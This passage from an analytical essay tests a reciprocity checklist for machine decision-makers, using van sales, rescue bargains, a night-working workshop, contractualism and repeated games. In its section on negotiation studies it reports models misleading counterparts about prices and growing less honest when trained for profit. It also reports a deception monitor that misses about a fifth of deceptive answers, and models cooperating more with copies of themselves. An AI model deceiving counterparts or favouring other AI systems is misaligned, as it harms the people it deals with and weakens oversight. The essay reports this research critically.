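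The judgement about the blade depends on that disagreement. The woman never asked for it, so under the checklist the neighbour has no claim to any of his £40. Becker's account better supports the verdict that she should pay part of the cost because she now has a better tool, provided that uninvited goods count.

### How much a seller has to tell

No exchange is fully informed. The seller of the van cannot describe every scratch, and the buyer would not want him to. Doolittle replies that the institute does not require omniscience, only that "no one can lie without measurable cost". This rule is sensible, but it differs from requiring full information, because a seller who stays silent about the gearbox has not lied.

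Štěpán's requirement to tell the other side everything it needs to know does cover silence, but it may cover too much. He suggests that selling property you expect to lose value, without saying so, may be fraud. Many sales happen because the two sides expect different things, and people would have less reason to study a market if they had to share their conclusions with everyone they traded with. For example, a geologist would not spend £5,000 finding out whether there is copper under a field if she had to tell the owner the result before making an offer.

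The gearbox differs from the copper in a few ways that a decision-maker could check. The seller probably learned about the fault just by driving the van, it concerns the thing he is selling, he could mention it in a sentence, and the buyer could not easily discover it alone. A duty to disclose facts of this kind would cover most of the silences that people resent. It would leave borderline cases, such as a house seller who knows that the neighbours are noisy.

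### Consent under desperate need

A deal can meet all six criteria and still be one that most people would call exploitation. For example, a man's car breaks down in a desert and he has no water. The only driver to pass all day offers him a lift to the nearest town for £5,000. The trip will cost her £50 in fuel and time. She tells him everything, guarantees to get him there, harms nobody else, and leaves him far better off than he was. She has not threatened him, because the danger existed before she arrived.

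One can defend the £5,000 price on the grounds that fewer drivers might stop if the law capped it at £50, and that a man who pays £5,000 is better off than one who dies. That is a reason against a very low cap, but the law could still set a limit below £5,000. Courts that deal with rescue at sea have long refused to enforce extortionate bargains and have instead awarded a reasonable sum, enough to make rescue worthwhile.

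Doolittle offers another solution by including "proportionality" in his test of reciprocity. It is not one of Štěpán's criteria, and applying it requires deciding what the price should be proportionate to. £5,000 is a hundred times too much if measured against the driver's costs, but very little compared with the value of the man's life. Cost plus a generous reward for the trouble seems the better measure, because the driver did nothing to create the value of the man's life, but nothing in the checklist supports choosing it.

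A model might well enforce the £5,000 contract, given that GPT-4o enforced contracts strictly in Katz's experiments on hardship. But those cases involved hardship during a contract, not a contract that took advantage of hardship.

### Costs to everyone else

Almost everything people do makes somebody worse off in some way. A new café takes customers from the old one. Someone who bids for a van at an auction raises the price for the other bidders. Doolittle's rule for such effects, "If you can't warrant the cost, you don't get to create it," would stop the new café from opening if taken literally.

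Economists usually reply that the old café has lost nothing it owned, because its customers were always free to go elsewhere. The institute cannot easily give this reply, because Štěpán counts opportunities and relationships among the interests that people can own, and a café's regulars seem to be both. He could say that a rival who wins customers honestly does not violate the café's interest, but he would then need a rule for which losses count as violations. Doolittle assumes such a rule when he defines a moral action as one that imposes no "unjust costs", since the decision-maker must know which costs are unjust before it can apply the definition.

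The test needs a threshold even for costs that clearly count. Suppose the exhaust from one van costs each of 10,000 people a penny a year. Nobody could sensibly collect 10,000 consents over a total of £100, so a decision-maker would ignore the cost. But if 1,000 people buy such vans, each resident loses £10 a year and the town loses £100,000, although every sale passed the test. A threshold for single dealings therefore needs some check on the total as well. A tax or a general limit on exhaust would probably do this better than a verdict on each sale.

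### Gains and losses compared with what

The van buyer lost £1,000 compared with never having met the seller, and £2,000 compared with getting the sound van he thought he was buying. English law uses both baselines. Damages for breach of contract usually aim to put the buyer where he would be if the promise had been true, and damages for deceit aim to put him where he would be without the lie. Štěpán's warranty allows restitution, repair or replacement as if they were equivalent. But a refund leaves the buyer with no gain, while a repair gives him the £1,000 gain he expected, so it matters who chooses the remedy.

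Whether a dealing was voluntary can also depend on the baseline. Suppose a laundry pays a factory £1,000 to stop making smoke. If the laundry has a right to clean air, the factory got the money by threatening to keep violating that right, and the deal fails the test. If the factory was there first and has earned a right to make smoke, it sold something it owned, and the deal passes. Likewise, in the desert bargain, if drivers have a duty to pick up people who would otherwise die, the driver was threatening to withhold what she already owed.

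Deciding who owns what first resolves the laundry example, but not Widerquist's problem of people who own nothing. If a man who owns nothing accepts a terrible job, he and his employer both benefit compared with his having no job. But if the baseline is a fairer distribution of property, the employer may be taking advantage of him. The checklist doesn't specify which baseline to use, so whoever programs a machine to apply it has to choose one.

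### Family, nation and foreigners

When Štěpán exempts "necessary" duties to family, community and nation, his only concession to consent is that people may leave the country. His own first criterion says that consent does not count when someone obtains it by threatening a person's relationships, and emigrants lose many of theirs, so this is poor consent. David Hume mocked a similar argument by comparing it to telling a man who was carried aboard a ship asleep that he accepts the captain's authority because he is free to jump into the sea.

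Becker provides a better defence. He bases parental authority, obedience to law and obligations to future generations on reciprocity itself, so people can owe something to those who raised and protected them without having agreed to it. This is a minority position, since by his own account most philosophers find reciprocity unproblematic only where transactions are fully voluntary. His defence would also limit these duties, because a return for benefits should be in proportion to them. A man whose father beat and neglected him would owe his father very little. Štěpán's exemption is limited only by the word "necessary", but his theory suggests a limit like Becker's, since he argues elsewhere that a man asked to respect a property norm must have a reasonable expectation of getting something back.

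The other exception is for costs to people under a different system of law. Suppose a factory saves £10,000 a year by tipping waste into a river, at a cost of £50,000 to a village downstream. The dealing fails the test if the village is in the same country as the factory, but passes if it is across the border.

A court's limited jurisdiction may explain why the village gets no remedy, but it does not explain why a test of reciprocity should approve the dumping. The rule is symmetrical in that the village's own courts may ignore the factory's interests in return, but the village is downstream and cannot send waste back to the factory. The exception also conflicts with Doolittle's answers. He calls the standard universal and compares it to weights and measures, which are the same for foreigners. He also says that refusing reciprocity amounts to declaring war, so the villagers might reasonably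 see the exception as a declaration of war against them.

Even with both exceptions, the checklist still tests reciprocity in ordinary exchanges between members of one society. The duties to family and nation could become reciprocal in Becker's sense if the institute limited them in proportion to the benefits received. The same limit would not make the exclusion of foreigners reciprocal, because the exclusion lets one side impose losses on the other without consent or compensation. It is a principle of loyalty, and a decision-maker that serves people on both sides of a border would have to drop it or favour one side.

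### How models judge consent and disclosure

Ordinary people and lawyers think differently about lies and consent, and models seem to have picked up the ordinary view. The legal scholar Roseanna Sommers asked people about a customer who buys something only to earn reward points and plans to give the item away. In one version, the clerk says the item is a bicycle when it is a camera. In the other, he falsely says the purchase will earn points. Arbel (2025), in *The Generative Reasonable Person*, repeated the experiment with eight models playing invented people of varied ages, incomes and politics. All ratings run from 1 to 7.

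| | Lie about what the item is | Lie about the points |
|---|---|---|
| How much the lie mattered, according to people | 5.46 | 6.31 |
| How much the lie mattered, according to models | 5.00 | 6.41 |
| How far the customer consented, according to people | 3.68 | 4.72 |
| How far the customer consented, according to models | 2.08 | 2.42 |

Both groups judged that the lie about points mattered more but left more of the customer's consent intact. Under the usual legal doctrine, a lie that matters more should damage consent more. The hidden gearbox resembles the lie about points, because the buyer did get a van. A model that followed ordinary opinion might therefore underrate the damage to the buyer's consent, though the models found much less consent than people did in both versions. Arbel ran each case in a fresh session so that a model could not compare the two versions. But Sommers published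 her study in 2020, so the models' training data may have included descriptions of it.

Arbel also tested a case in which staff and a flyer promised no fees but the small print allowed a $2.99 charge on each payment. All eight models rated the likelihood that a court would enforce the fee highest, the customer's real consent to it second, and its fairness lowest. Laypeople and lawyers rank the three in the same order. This is encouraging, because applying the checklist requires distinguishing consent, fairness and enforceability.

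A third experiment is relevant to judging whether a seller was irresponsible. On a 21-point scale, people judged someone who skipped a precaution 4.98 points more harshly when 90% of others took it than when 10% did. For the models, the difference was 9.71 points. The cost of the precaution affected both sets of judgements less than how common it was. A model that gives this much weight to common practice may be too lenient with a seller who skips a cheap inspection that other sellers also skip.

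Models do worse at dealing fairly than at judging deals fairly. Miceli-Barone and colleagues had five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, bargain over groceries. When only one side knew both reservation prices, a model judge rated that side's honesty between 1.01 and 1.26 on a scale where 0 is an outright lie, 1 is misleading but technically true, and 2 is withholding without lying. In one negotiation, a seller that would have accepted $1.29 described $1.95 as a "fair price". Despite this dishonesty, the uninformed side got the larger share in every such condition.

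These scores overstate how often the models would fail the checklist. A grocer who conceals the lowest price he would take is not hiding a defect, and his customer probably does not need to know that price. Results also vary with the definition of deception. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) defined it as posing as a different type of buyer, and found it in only 4.0% of messages for one type and 1.4% for the other. Around half of the messages were truthful about the buyer's type, and most of the rest withheld it.

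Both studies used models to classify what other models wrote. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) tested a different model as a monitor, but its results give some idea of how far to trust such judges. When the monitor flagged an answer as deceptive, people agreed 94% of the time. People had judged about a fifth of the answers it cleared to be deceptive. A buyer who relied on a monitor like this to vet a seller's claims would rarely accuse an honest seller but would still miss some dishonest ones.

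Training can make the problem worse. When Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained models to earn more from bargaining, the models got better deals but became less honest. Training buyer and seller together produced aggressive bargaining that favoured the seller and left the two sides with less in total than untrained models had achieved.

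## Running the three tests as one machine procedure

A machine could run the three tests as one procedure, in which each step uses the results of earlier ones. A fixed program, which always gives the same output for the same input, could do some of the work. The rest would need a language model, because it involves interpreting what people wrote and did.

1. Establish the facts. A model reads the parties' statements and records, and lists what they agree on, what the records prove and what is still in dispute. A program can check that a receipt exists and that its date and amount match.
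2. List everyone the dealing affects. This needs a model, because the parties may not mention anyone else.
3. Identify what each person has at stake and what they have spent or risked for it. A program can add up the spending, but a model has to work out what it was for.
4. Assign title. A program can search a land register or apply a rule such as "the earlier user wins". A model has to interpret unwritten customs and decide what counts as use.
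5. Test the dealing for agreement, information and cover against loss. A program can work through the checklist, but a model has to judge whether a reply like "fine, whatever" was consent.
6. Return a verdict of permitted, forbidden, permitted on terms, or undetermined. A program can do this alone.

At the last step, the program permits a dealing that passes for everyone whose claims it affects. If the dealing fails but a payment or a change would fix it, the program permits it on those terms. If nothing would fix it, the program forbids it. The program returns "undetermined" only when an open question could change the result, which it checks by trying each possible answer. If a receipt is missing, for example, but the verdict would be the same with or without it, the program returns that verdict.

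Schneider's *Constitutional agents for online governance* sorts existing institutions in a similar way. On Reddit, for example, moderators use judgement to make policy and mediate quarrels, while a tool called Automod applies rules they have programmed. The paper also classes the impeachment of an American president as deterministic. Counting the votes is deterministic, but legislators use judgement to cast them. Most of the six steps likewise apply a fixed operation to inputs that depend on somebody's judgement.

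### A workshop that wants to work at night

A furniture workshop wants to run its machines until 2 a.m., which would earn it an extra £400 a week. Household A, on one side, would lose £150 a week in disturbed sleep, even though it has paid for soundproofing. Household B, on the other side, would lose £90 and has done nothing to show that it cares about quiet. Each loss is the smallest weekly payment for which that household would accept the noise. Assume for now that the machine decision-maker has all these figures.

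The model lists the workshop and both households as affected, then looks for demonstrated interests. The workshop has invested in its equipment. A's soundproofing suggests an interest in quiet, though the model has to check that A didn't install it to contain its own noise, such as drumming. B has demonstrated no interest, perhaps because its members are tenants who aren't allowed to alter the walls. A decision-maker that counted only demonstrated interests would drop B at this point, but counting basic needs as well would keep B on the list, since everyone needs sleep.

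Next, the machine has to settle who holds the right to decide about noise at night. If a local rule requires quiet after 11 p.m., the households hold it, and the workshop needs their consent. A will want at least £150 and B at least £90, while the workshop will pay no more than £400. The verdict is "permitted on terms", with a total payment between £240 and £400. If only A counts, the payment can be as low as £150, and B gets nothing.

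If the street is zoned for industry and the rules allow night work, the workshop holds the right. The noise then violates nobody's claim, so the verdict is "permitted". The households could offer to pay the workshop to stop, but quiet is worth only £240 to them and the workshop would want at least £400.

| Basis for the verdict | Verdict | Workshop's weekly gain | A's weekly gain | B's weekly gain |
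|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of welfare | Permitted | £400 | −£150 | −£90 |
| Households hold the right, both count | Permitted on terms | £0 to £160 | £0 to £160 | £0 to £160 |
| Households hold the right, only A counts | Permitted on terms | £0 to £250 | £0 to £250 | −£90 |
| Workshop holds the right | Permitted | £400 | −£150 | −£90 |

A decision-maker that only added up welfare would permit the work because £400 is more than £240, and would have no reason to require a payment.

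Leaving B out can also produce a bargain that lowers total welfare. Suppose night work were worth only £200 a week to the workshop. It could pay A £170 and both would gain, but B would still lose £90, so the three together would be £40 a week worse off. Adding up everyone's welfare or requiring B's consent would have prevented this.

If the machine requires consent, it does not need to know how much anyone loses, because each household decides what payment to accept. A decision-maker that adds up welfare needs those figures, and A could stop the work by claiming to lose £350. Someone who exaggerates in a negotiation risks losing the payment. But negotiations can fail. If B would settle for £90, A could hold out for £310, and if A would settle for £150, B could hold out for £250. If both hold out, they demand £560 in total and the workshop gives up.

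### Title decides who pays

The economist Ronald Coase explained this pattern in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960). He argued that if bargaining cost nothing, people would reach the arrangement worth most in total, whoever held the right. The workshop case fits his argument when both households count. Night work goes ahead whoever holds title, but the workshop pays the households at least £240 a week only if they hold it. Otherwise, they bear the £240 weekly loss themselves.

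Coase also pointed out that each side can harm the other in such cases. The noise keeps the households awake, while a rule of quiet costs the workshop £400. The reciprocity test relies on title to determine which side is imposing on the other, so it cannot also justify how title is assigned.

One of Coase's examples was the English case *Sturges v Bridgman*. A confectioner had used noisy equipment for more than 20 years before a doctor built a consulting room against the wall. The court ruled for the doctor, but a program applying the rule "the earlier user wins" would have ruled for the confectioner.

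Coase stressed that real bargaining is costly. If reaching and enforcing an agreement cost more than £160 a week, the households' right to quiet would stop the work. An agreement is probably easy to reach between two households, but not among 200 that each hold a veto.

Poverty can have a similar effect. Suppose again that night work is worth £200 and the workshop holds the right. Quiet is worth £240 to the households, but if B can spare only £40 a week, they can raise no more than £190, and the work goes ahead. If the households had held the right, they would have refused any offer the workshop could afford, and the street would have been quiet. A designer therefore can't assign title carelessly and trust bargaining to correct the result.

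The Natural Law Institute's shorter rule, which requires consent or compensation, would avoid holdouts. If the workshop paid A £150 and B £90, it could start work without asking anyone. It would keep all of the remaining £160, and the machine would again need figures for the households' true losses.

### What a contractualist would decide

A contractualist who follows T. M. Scanlon would look for a principle that none of the three could reasonably reject. A could reject unpaid night work, because it would lose £150 a week that the workshop could easily afford to make up. The workshop could reject a complete ban, because it would give up £400 when it could compensate everyone for £240. Night work with compensation leaves the households no worse off and the workshop £160 better off, so it is the hardest to reject.

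The contractualist also reaches "permitted on terms", but without settling title first. B counts because it has a reason to object, even if it has never acted on that reason. That seems clearly better than leaving B out.

Title can become relevant again, though. The workshop might reply that it paid extra for premises where the rules allowed night work, and that compensating the neighbours would make it pay twice. A contractualist has to give some weight to the workshop's expectation that it could work at night without paying more, but it is not obvious how much.

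Scanlon's method also differs from adding up welfare because it compares one person's complaint with another's. If the noise cost 500 households £1 each, the total loss would exceed the workshop's gain, but each household's complaint would be small.

David Gauthier's version of contractualism gives an exact price. He thought rational bargainers would each give up the same proportion of the most they could claim. If the starting point is no night work, there is £160 to divide. All three must agree, so each could claim the whole amount, and equal concessions leave each with a third. The workshop would pay A about £203 and B about £143, and would keep about £53. The checklist cannot produce such a figure. But the figure depends on the starting point, which the workshop would dispute if it believed it already had the right to work at night.

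### Runcible and the certificate proposal

Doolittle's software, Runcible, is meant to apply the institute's tests to language models. An undated post on his Substack, written about him in the third person, describes it as an outer layer that leaves the model unchanged. The layer tests every important output for truth, reciprocity, possibility (whether people could carry out what it describes) and liability. An output that breaks the rules either fails or comes back with its limits and unresolved conditions stated. The layer also records each decision. A companion system, Runcible OS, stores an organisation's roles, resources and history so the model does not have to keep them in its limited working memory. The intended users include governments, hospitals, banks and lawyers.

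The same post lists conditions for stopping models from cutting corners when they write code, one of which is that checking against the rules should drive the writing rather than follow it. An outer layer that tests a model's outputs seems to violate this condition. Doolittle could reply that the layer can keep rejecting outputs until one passes, which comes close to building the rules in. But the post doesn't explain what carries out the tests. If another language model decides whether a dealing is reciprocal, it may make the same mistakes as the model it checks.

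The post contains no test results, and web searches found no independent evaluation of Runcible, so the only evidence that it works is currently Doolittle's own claim.

*Upholding Epistemic Agency* (Jülich, 2026) proposes a stricter rule for areas where errors could seriously harm people or public debate. A system may assert or deny a claim only if it can produce a certificate, and must otherwise answer "undetermined". The certificate sets out the claim, where and when the claim applies, the assumptions, and the evidence and its sources. Auditors must be able to check the certificate, and others must be able to challenge it. The idea comes from the mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer, who thought a mathematical statement was neither true nor false until somebody had proved or refuted it.

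Jülich illustrates the rule with a fictional energy minister accused of corruption. The system scores how strongly the public record supports the accusation, expressed as a range. It may assert that the minister is corrupt only if the whole range is at or above 0.7, and deny it only if the whole range is below 0.7. After the first press reports, the range is 0.42 to 0.81, so the system returns "undetermined". After a congressional committee publishes documents and sworn testimony, the range becomes 0.76 to 0.84, and the system may assert the claim. If the committee had cleared him, the range might have been 0.12 to 0.29, and the system could have denied it.

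In the workshop case, suppose the machine can establish only that night work is worth between £350 and £450, and that the households would lose between £170 and £310 in total. The gain exceeds the loss by at least £40, so the machine may assert that the work increases total welfare. If the work could be worth as little as £300, the machine would have to answer "undetermined". To establish who holds the right to quiet, the certificate would need something like a lease or a local regulation, because no range of figures could settle that.

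Jülich supports the proposal with argument, not experiments, and it has practical problems. For large language models, the guaranteed ranges tend to become too wide to be useful, so Jülich would accept statistical substitutes. A cautious system might also answer "undetermined" so often that people go back to a less careful one.

An answer of "undetermined" also favours one side. It leaves A awake if the workshop already works at night, and keeps the workshop's machines idle if it is waiting for permission. Courts deal with this by placing the burden of proof on one side, and a machine would need a similar rule. Jülich leaves it to institutions to decide what should follow from the answer, and warns that people who are poorly represented in the data may get it more often than others. B, which has left no evidence of its interest, is the kind of household likely to suffer from this.

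### The model still supplies the inputs

A fixed program cannot correct a mistake in its description of the street if it has no other evidence about the street. If the model leaves B off the list of affected parties, the program will complete the remaining steps correctly and approve a payment to A alone. A certificate can prove that a lease exists, but someone still has to decide whether "reasonable trade use" in the lease includes running a saw at midnight.

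Small errors add up over the six steps. If each step is right 95% of the time and errors are independent, the chance that all six are right is 0.95⁶, or about 74%. To get all six right 95% of the time, each step would have to be right about 99.1% of the time.

The verdict may still be right when a step is wrong. If the model put A's loss at £200 instead of £150, night work would still be worth more than it cost, though A's minimum payment would be wrong. A mistake about title would change who had to pay. Testers should therefore measure how often an error at each step changes the verdict, and work hardest on the steps where errors often change it.

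Errors are unlikely to be independent, because the same model does most of the interpreting from the same documents. If the workshop's owner writes well and B's tenants write very little, the model might misjudge the facts, the parties and the question of consent, all in the owner's favour. This correlation makes a flawless run more likely. If the errors always occurred together, all six steps would be right 95% of the time, compared with 70% if no two errors occurred together. But errors that occur together are harder to notice, because each wrong step seems to confirm the others.

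Asking a second model to check the first has the same problem. Suppose each is wrong in 5% of cases. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong in one case in 400, but if the second is wrong in half the cases where the first is wrong, both will be wrong in one case in 40. Models learn from much of the same text and go through similar training, so some overlap is likely, but testers would have to measure how much there is in disputes like this one. New evidence would be a better check than a second opinion on the old evidence, and the simplest way to get it is to ask B whether the noise is a problem.

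A model's errors can also repeat across cases. If a thousand towns use the same model and it tends to overlook tenants, it will probably overlook them in every one. A hundred human judges, by contrast, will make different mistakes, and some will notice when the others go wrong.

In *The Hard Part Is ∆*, Hughes and Nguyen (2026) suggest safeguards for a similar procedure, which detects a conflict between values, classifies it, settles it, discloses the trade-off and keeps a log. Their system chooses its rule and answer before it writes an explanation, so that it can't pick a rule to suit the explanation. It reruns the case with controlled changes to check that it still selects the same rule, and it logs its decision in fixed fields instead of free text. These measures would make errors easier to trace, but they report no test results. Their small benchmark checks whether a system follows their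 framework, and they leave comparison with people's moral judgements to future work.

### Decidability gained or moved

A question is decidable if a stated procedure can settle it without the decider adding its own preference. The workshop case is mostly arithmetic once someone has specified who counts and who holds the right to quiet. But those two choices were made without arithmetic, and they determine who pays whom.

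Hughes and Nguyen separate the two kinds of problem by asking whether better measurement would make the conflict disappear. A sound meter will help if the parties disagree about how loud the machines are, but no instrument can establish whether B should count when it has done nothing to show an interest. For conflicts of the second kind, Hughes and Nguyen would have the designers give each moral theory a weight in advance. The machine then scores every permissible option under each theory, multiplies the scores by the weights and picks the option with the highest total.

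The result can then depend on the weights. Suppose that arranging a payment to the households costs £32 a week in time and fees. Total welfare rises by £160 if the workshop works at night without paying, by £128 if it works at night and pays, and not at all if it does not work at night. Rescaled so that the best option scores 1 and the worst 0, these become 1, 0.8 and 0. Under a theory on which the households hold the right, working without paying might score 0 and the other two options 1.

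| | Unpaid night work | Night work with payment | No night work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score for total welfare | 1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Score for respecting the households' right | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.10 |
| Total with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.30 |

Both sets of weights favour welfare, but the workshop pays nothing under the first and has to pay under the second. Hughes and Nguyen use the same weights in a two-option example to show how a verdict can reverse. Their suggested rescaling would normally prevent a reversal in that example, because each theory would give its favourite option 1 and the other 0, so the theory with more than half the weight would always win. The method of scaling is therefore another choice that can affect the verdict, and few laypeople would think to question it.

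Jülich proves that a system that always answers yes or no, and backs every answer with a sound certificate, must already have a way to decide every case within its scope. A designer without such a method can avoid "undetermined" only by giving up certificates or narrowing the scope. Jülich acknowledges that narrowing the scope only reclassifies the hard cases. For example, a designer could limit the machine to disputes in which everyone affected has spent money on their interest. That would improve the machine's record without stopping the noise B hears from the saw.

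So the procedure mostly moves the difficult choices into the definitions, but this can be worthwhile. A council that sets quiet hours before it knows which households or businesses will benefit has less room for favouritism than a model that decides after reading both sides' letters. People can also read the rule, plan around it and campaign to change it. Jülich makes a similar argument for setting the threshold for asserting a claim outside the model and publishing it.

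This advantage disappears if the definitions contain words like "reasonable" or "necessary" that the model has to interpret in each case. Its preferences can then affect the verdict again in ways that are difficult to see. A ban on machinery after 11 p.m. settles nearly every dispute, but it will sometimes be wrong, for example when a baker has to start at 3 a.m. and the only neighbour is deaf. A ban on unreasonable noise could allow for the baker, but it leaves the decision to whoever applies it.

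## Whether the decision-maker can reciprocate and answer for its decisions

A model that settles the hedge-trimmer dispute has to apply the reciprocity test to what the neighbours did. It does not have to return favours itself, and doing so would make it a worse judge. If the woman had recommended the service to her friends and the neighbour had given it a rude review, an impartial decision-maker would ignore both facts.

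A machine that takes part in a deal needs to do more than one that only judges it. Suppose the same model runs a tool-hire business, renting out trimmers, buying blades and promising refunds. Its customers need to know that it can recognise a fair deal and will keep its side of one. Someone must answer for the model's mistakes in either role, though not necessarily in the same way.

### When returning cooperation pays

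Game theorists study reciprocal conduct through the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two neighbours each decide every weekend whether to lend the other a tool. If both lend, each gains 3 points, and if neither does, each gains 1. If only one lends, the borrower gains 5 and the lender gets 0. Each neighbour gains more by refusing, whatever the other does, but if both refuse, each gets 1 point instead of the 3 they would get if both lent. Game theorists call lending "cooperating" and refusing "defecting".

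Repetition can change the best choice, because a neighbour who meets a refusal can respond the next weekend. Let *w* be the weight a player gives the next round compared with this one. For a player who cares equally about every round, *w* is simply the chance that there will be another. Against a partner who cooperates until the first defection and never again, the totals are:

Always cooperating: 3 + 3*w* + 3*w*² + … = 3 ÷ (1 − *w*)

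Always defecting: 5 + *w* + *w*² + … = 5 + *w* ÷ (1 − *w*)

Cooperating does at least as well when *w* ≥ (5 − 3) ÷ (5 − 1) = 0.5.

A more forgiving partner is easier to exploit. The tit for tat strategy starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move. A player facing it can alternate between defecting and cooperating, which earns 5 and then 0 instead of 3 and 3. Steady cooperation earns at least as much only if 3 + 3*w* ≥ 5, so *w* has to be at least two-thirds.

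These sums assume things a language model may lack, such as memory. A system that starts every conversation afresh cannot withhold cooperation from a customer who cheated it yesterday, so the customer has less reason to deal fairly. The system also needs a lasting identity so that customers can punish it. If the tool-hire system can close its account and reopen under a new name, angry customers cannot do so, and the weight on its next round is close to zero however often it trades. The payoffs also have to matter to the system. A £500 fine gives it no reason to behave if losing £500 neither hurts it nor hinders anything it is trying to do.

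A developer can provide a record of past dealings and a permanent account. It can also train the system to cooperate regardless of incentives, which might make the system a very reliable partner. But customers would then rely on the developer not to change the training.

### How models play repeated games

The best-known experiments are in *Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, *Nature Human Behaviour*, 2025), which had GPT-4 and four other models play 1,224 ten-round games, including prisoner's dilemmas. GPT-4 began by cooperating, but when its partner defected in the first round and cooperated in the other nine, GPT-4 never cooperated again. Changing the story, labels or length of the game made little difference, except in two versions that gave the payoffs in coins. GPT-4 did resume cooperating when the researchers told it that the other player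 sometimes made mistakes.

Defecting is the textbook solution when both players know the game has ten rounds, even though it makes GPT-4's play look vindictive. Neither player has a reason to cooperate in the tenth round, so neither has one in the ninth, and so on back to the first. GPT-4 did not change its play in the last round, or when the researchers varied the chance of another round, and this is stronger evidence that it is a poor strategist.

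Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, used the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 and varied the chance that a match would end after each round. Their models played each other and simple programs such as tit for tat in seven tournaments. Strategies that scored well got more copies in the next phase. The totals below are for play against a partner who never forgives, without the tournaments' 30-round limit.

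| Chance of ending after each round | Total from always cooperating | Total from always defecting | How often Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated | How often GPT-4o mini cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 | 14 | 85.2% | 87.6% |
| 25% | 12 | 8 | 76.8% | 87.1% |
| 75% | 4 | 5.3 | 2.2% | 95.7% |

Gemini cooperated less as the future got shorter. GPT-4o mini did not, and it died out by the third phase of the tournament with the shortest matches. The exact figures are uncertain because GPT-4o mini had made only 194 decisions by then and each tournament ran once, but the gap between Gemini's 2% cooperation rate and GPT-4o mini's 96% is too large to dismiss. In a separate tournament that included Claude 3 Haiku, Claude cooperated 62.6% of the time immediately after a partner had exploited it, GPT-4o mini 47.3% and Gemini 9.1%. Developers have since replaced these small models, but the results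 still show that two models given identical instructions can treat others very differently.

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, on the prisoner's dilemma and three similar games. In one-off games, all the models except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time. Each model had instructions to maximise its own points, so this is weak evidence of how the models would treat a customer by default. The comparison of ways to restore cooperation is more useful. On the scale below, 0% means that everyone defects and 100% that everyone cooperates.

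| Arrangement | Average share of the possible gain |
|---|---|
| One-off game | 7% |
| Repeated game with the same partner | 59% |
| Changing partners, with a record of each partner's past play | 32% |
| The same, with records of the partner's earlier partners too | 23% |
| A mediator that can play on the models' behalf | 70% |
| A contract with payments that depend on what each player does | 80% |

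Repeated dealings with the same partner supported cooperation reasonably well, but reputation did not. When partners changed, models cooperated less with someone who had cooperated in the previous round than with someone who had no history, which is close to the reverse of reciprocity. A tool-hire system that behaved like this would be a poor partner for the many customers who use it only once.

Giving a system more memory doesn't reliably make it more cooperative. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) ran seven open models through four games of up to 500 rounds. Without memory, the models hardly cooperated in two of the games, and a record of the last two rounds sharply raised cooperation for most models. But in 18 of the 28 pairings of model and game, cooperation fell as the record grew longer. GPT-OSS-20B cooperated in 92.1% of prisoner's dilemma rounds when it could see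 two earlier rounds and in 20.6% when it could see 80. Replacing the real record with an invented one of the same length, in which everyone had cooperated, restored much of the cooperation. The decline was therefore mostly due to the uncooperative moves in the record, not its length.

The way a prompt describes a game or a partner can change whether a language model cooperates. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) gave nine models a one-off prisoner's dilemma and told them how similar their partner was. As the stated similarity rose from 0% to 100%, six of the models went from always defecting to always cooperating. Cooperating with a similar partner can be sensible, because a player whose partner thinks exactly as it does can expect the partner to make the same choice. But the result also suggests that a trading system might cooperate more with copies of itself than with its human customers.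 *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes work by Lorè and Heydari in which GPT-3.5's choices depended heavily on whether the prompt described, for example, diplomatic relations or a casual friendship. GPT-4 reasoned better about the game's structure. Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, found that models tended to cooperate when the prompt described several rounds and a game in which both players could gain, but they warn that their results depend on the prompt and the model.

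Models can follow reciprocal strategies, but none of these experiments shows a stable disposition to reciprocate. People may not reciprocate with machines either. In a large online experiment by Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025), people became less fair, less trusting and less cooperative when ChatGPT took over their partner's decision, even though a person still stood to gain or lose.

### Gauthier's case for constraint

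In repeated games, a player cooperates because of what will happen later. David Gauthier, whose bargaining theory gave an exact price for the workshop's noise, wanted a reason to cooperate that would hold even if two people met only once. His *Morals by Agreement* (1986) compares a straightforward maximiser, who always does whatever benefits her most at the time, with a constrained maximiser, who cooperates with people she expects to cooperate and defects against everyone else. If people can tell which disposition someone has, they will cooperate only with constrained maximisers, so even a selfish person would do better by becoming one.

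People read each other imperfectly, so the argument depends on how often they get it right. Let *r* be the share of people who are constrained, *p* the chance that two of them recognise each other and cooperate, and *q* the chance that a straightforward maximiser fools a constrained one. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, constraint pays when:

*p* ÷ *q* > (1 + 3*r*) ÷ 2*r*

If half of the population is constrained, the constrained members have to recognise each other more than 2.5 times as often as someone fools them. If only a tenth are constrained, the figure rises to 6.5.

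A machine's disposition could in principle be easier to check than a person's, because others could inspect its program. But nobody can yet determine a language model's disposition by examining its billions of parameters. Its past conduct is some evidence, though an update to the model may make that evidence outdated.

The argument gives nobody a reason to cooperate with those who have nothing to offer. Gauthier accepted that animals, the unborn and people with severe congenital disabilities fall outside a morality based on mutual benefit. A strict test of demonstrated interests would also miss many of them. His defenders can reply that parents and friends care about such people and will insist on protecting them as part of any bargain. They can add that everyone was once a baby and might become disabled, so self-interested people would agree to look after one another. These replies protect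 many people, but not a neglected child who was born disabled. It seems better to say that she has a claim because she can be harmed, whether or not anyone would gain by respecting it. An impartial judge can easily accept this, since its decision doesn't depend on what she could do for it.

Gauthier's argument also weakens when one party is strong enough to do without the others. David Hume imagined rational creatures too weak ever to make us feel their resentment. He thought humanity would require us to treat them gently, but justice would not apply. The repeated game gives a similar result. In the threshold (5 − 3) ÷ (5 − 1), the 1 is what a player gets after cooperation has broken down. If a neighbour owns enough tools to get 2 without any lending, he needs a weight of two-thirds before he has reason to cooperate. If he can get 3 without lending, the threshold is 1, and no finite future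 is long enough to give him a reason.

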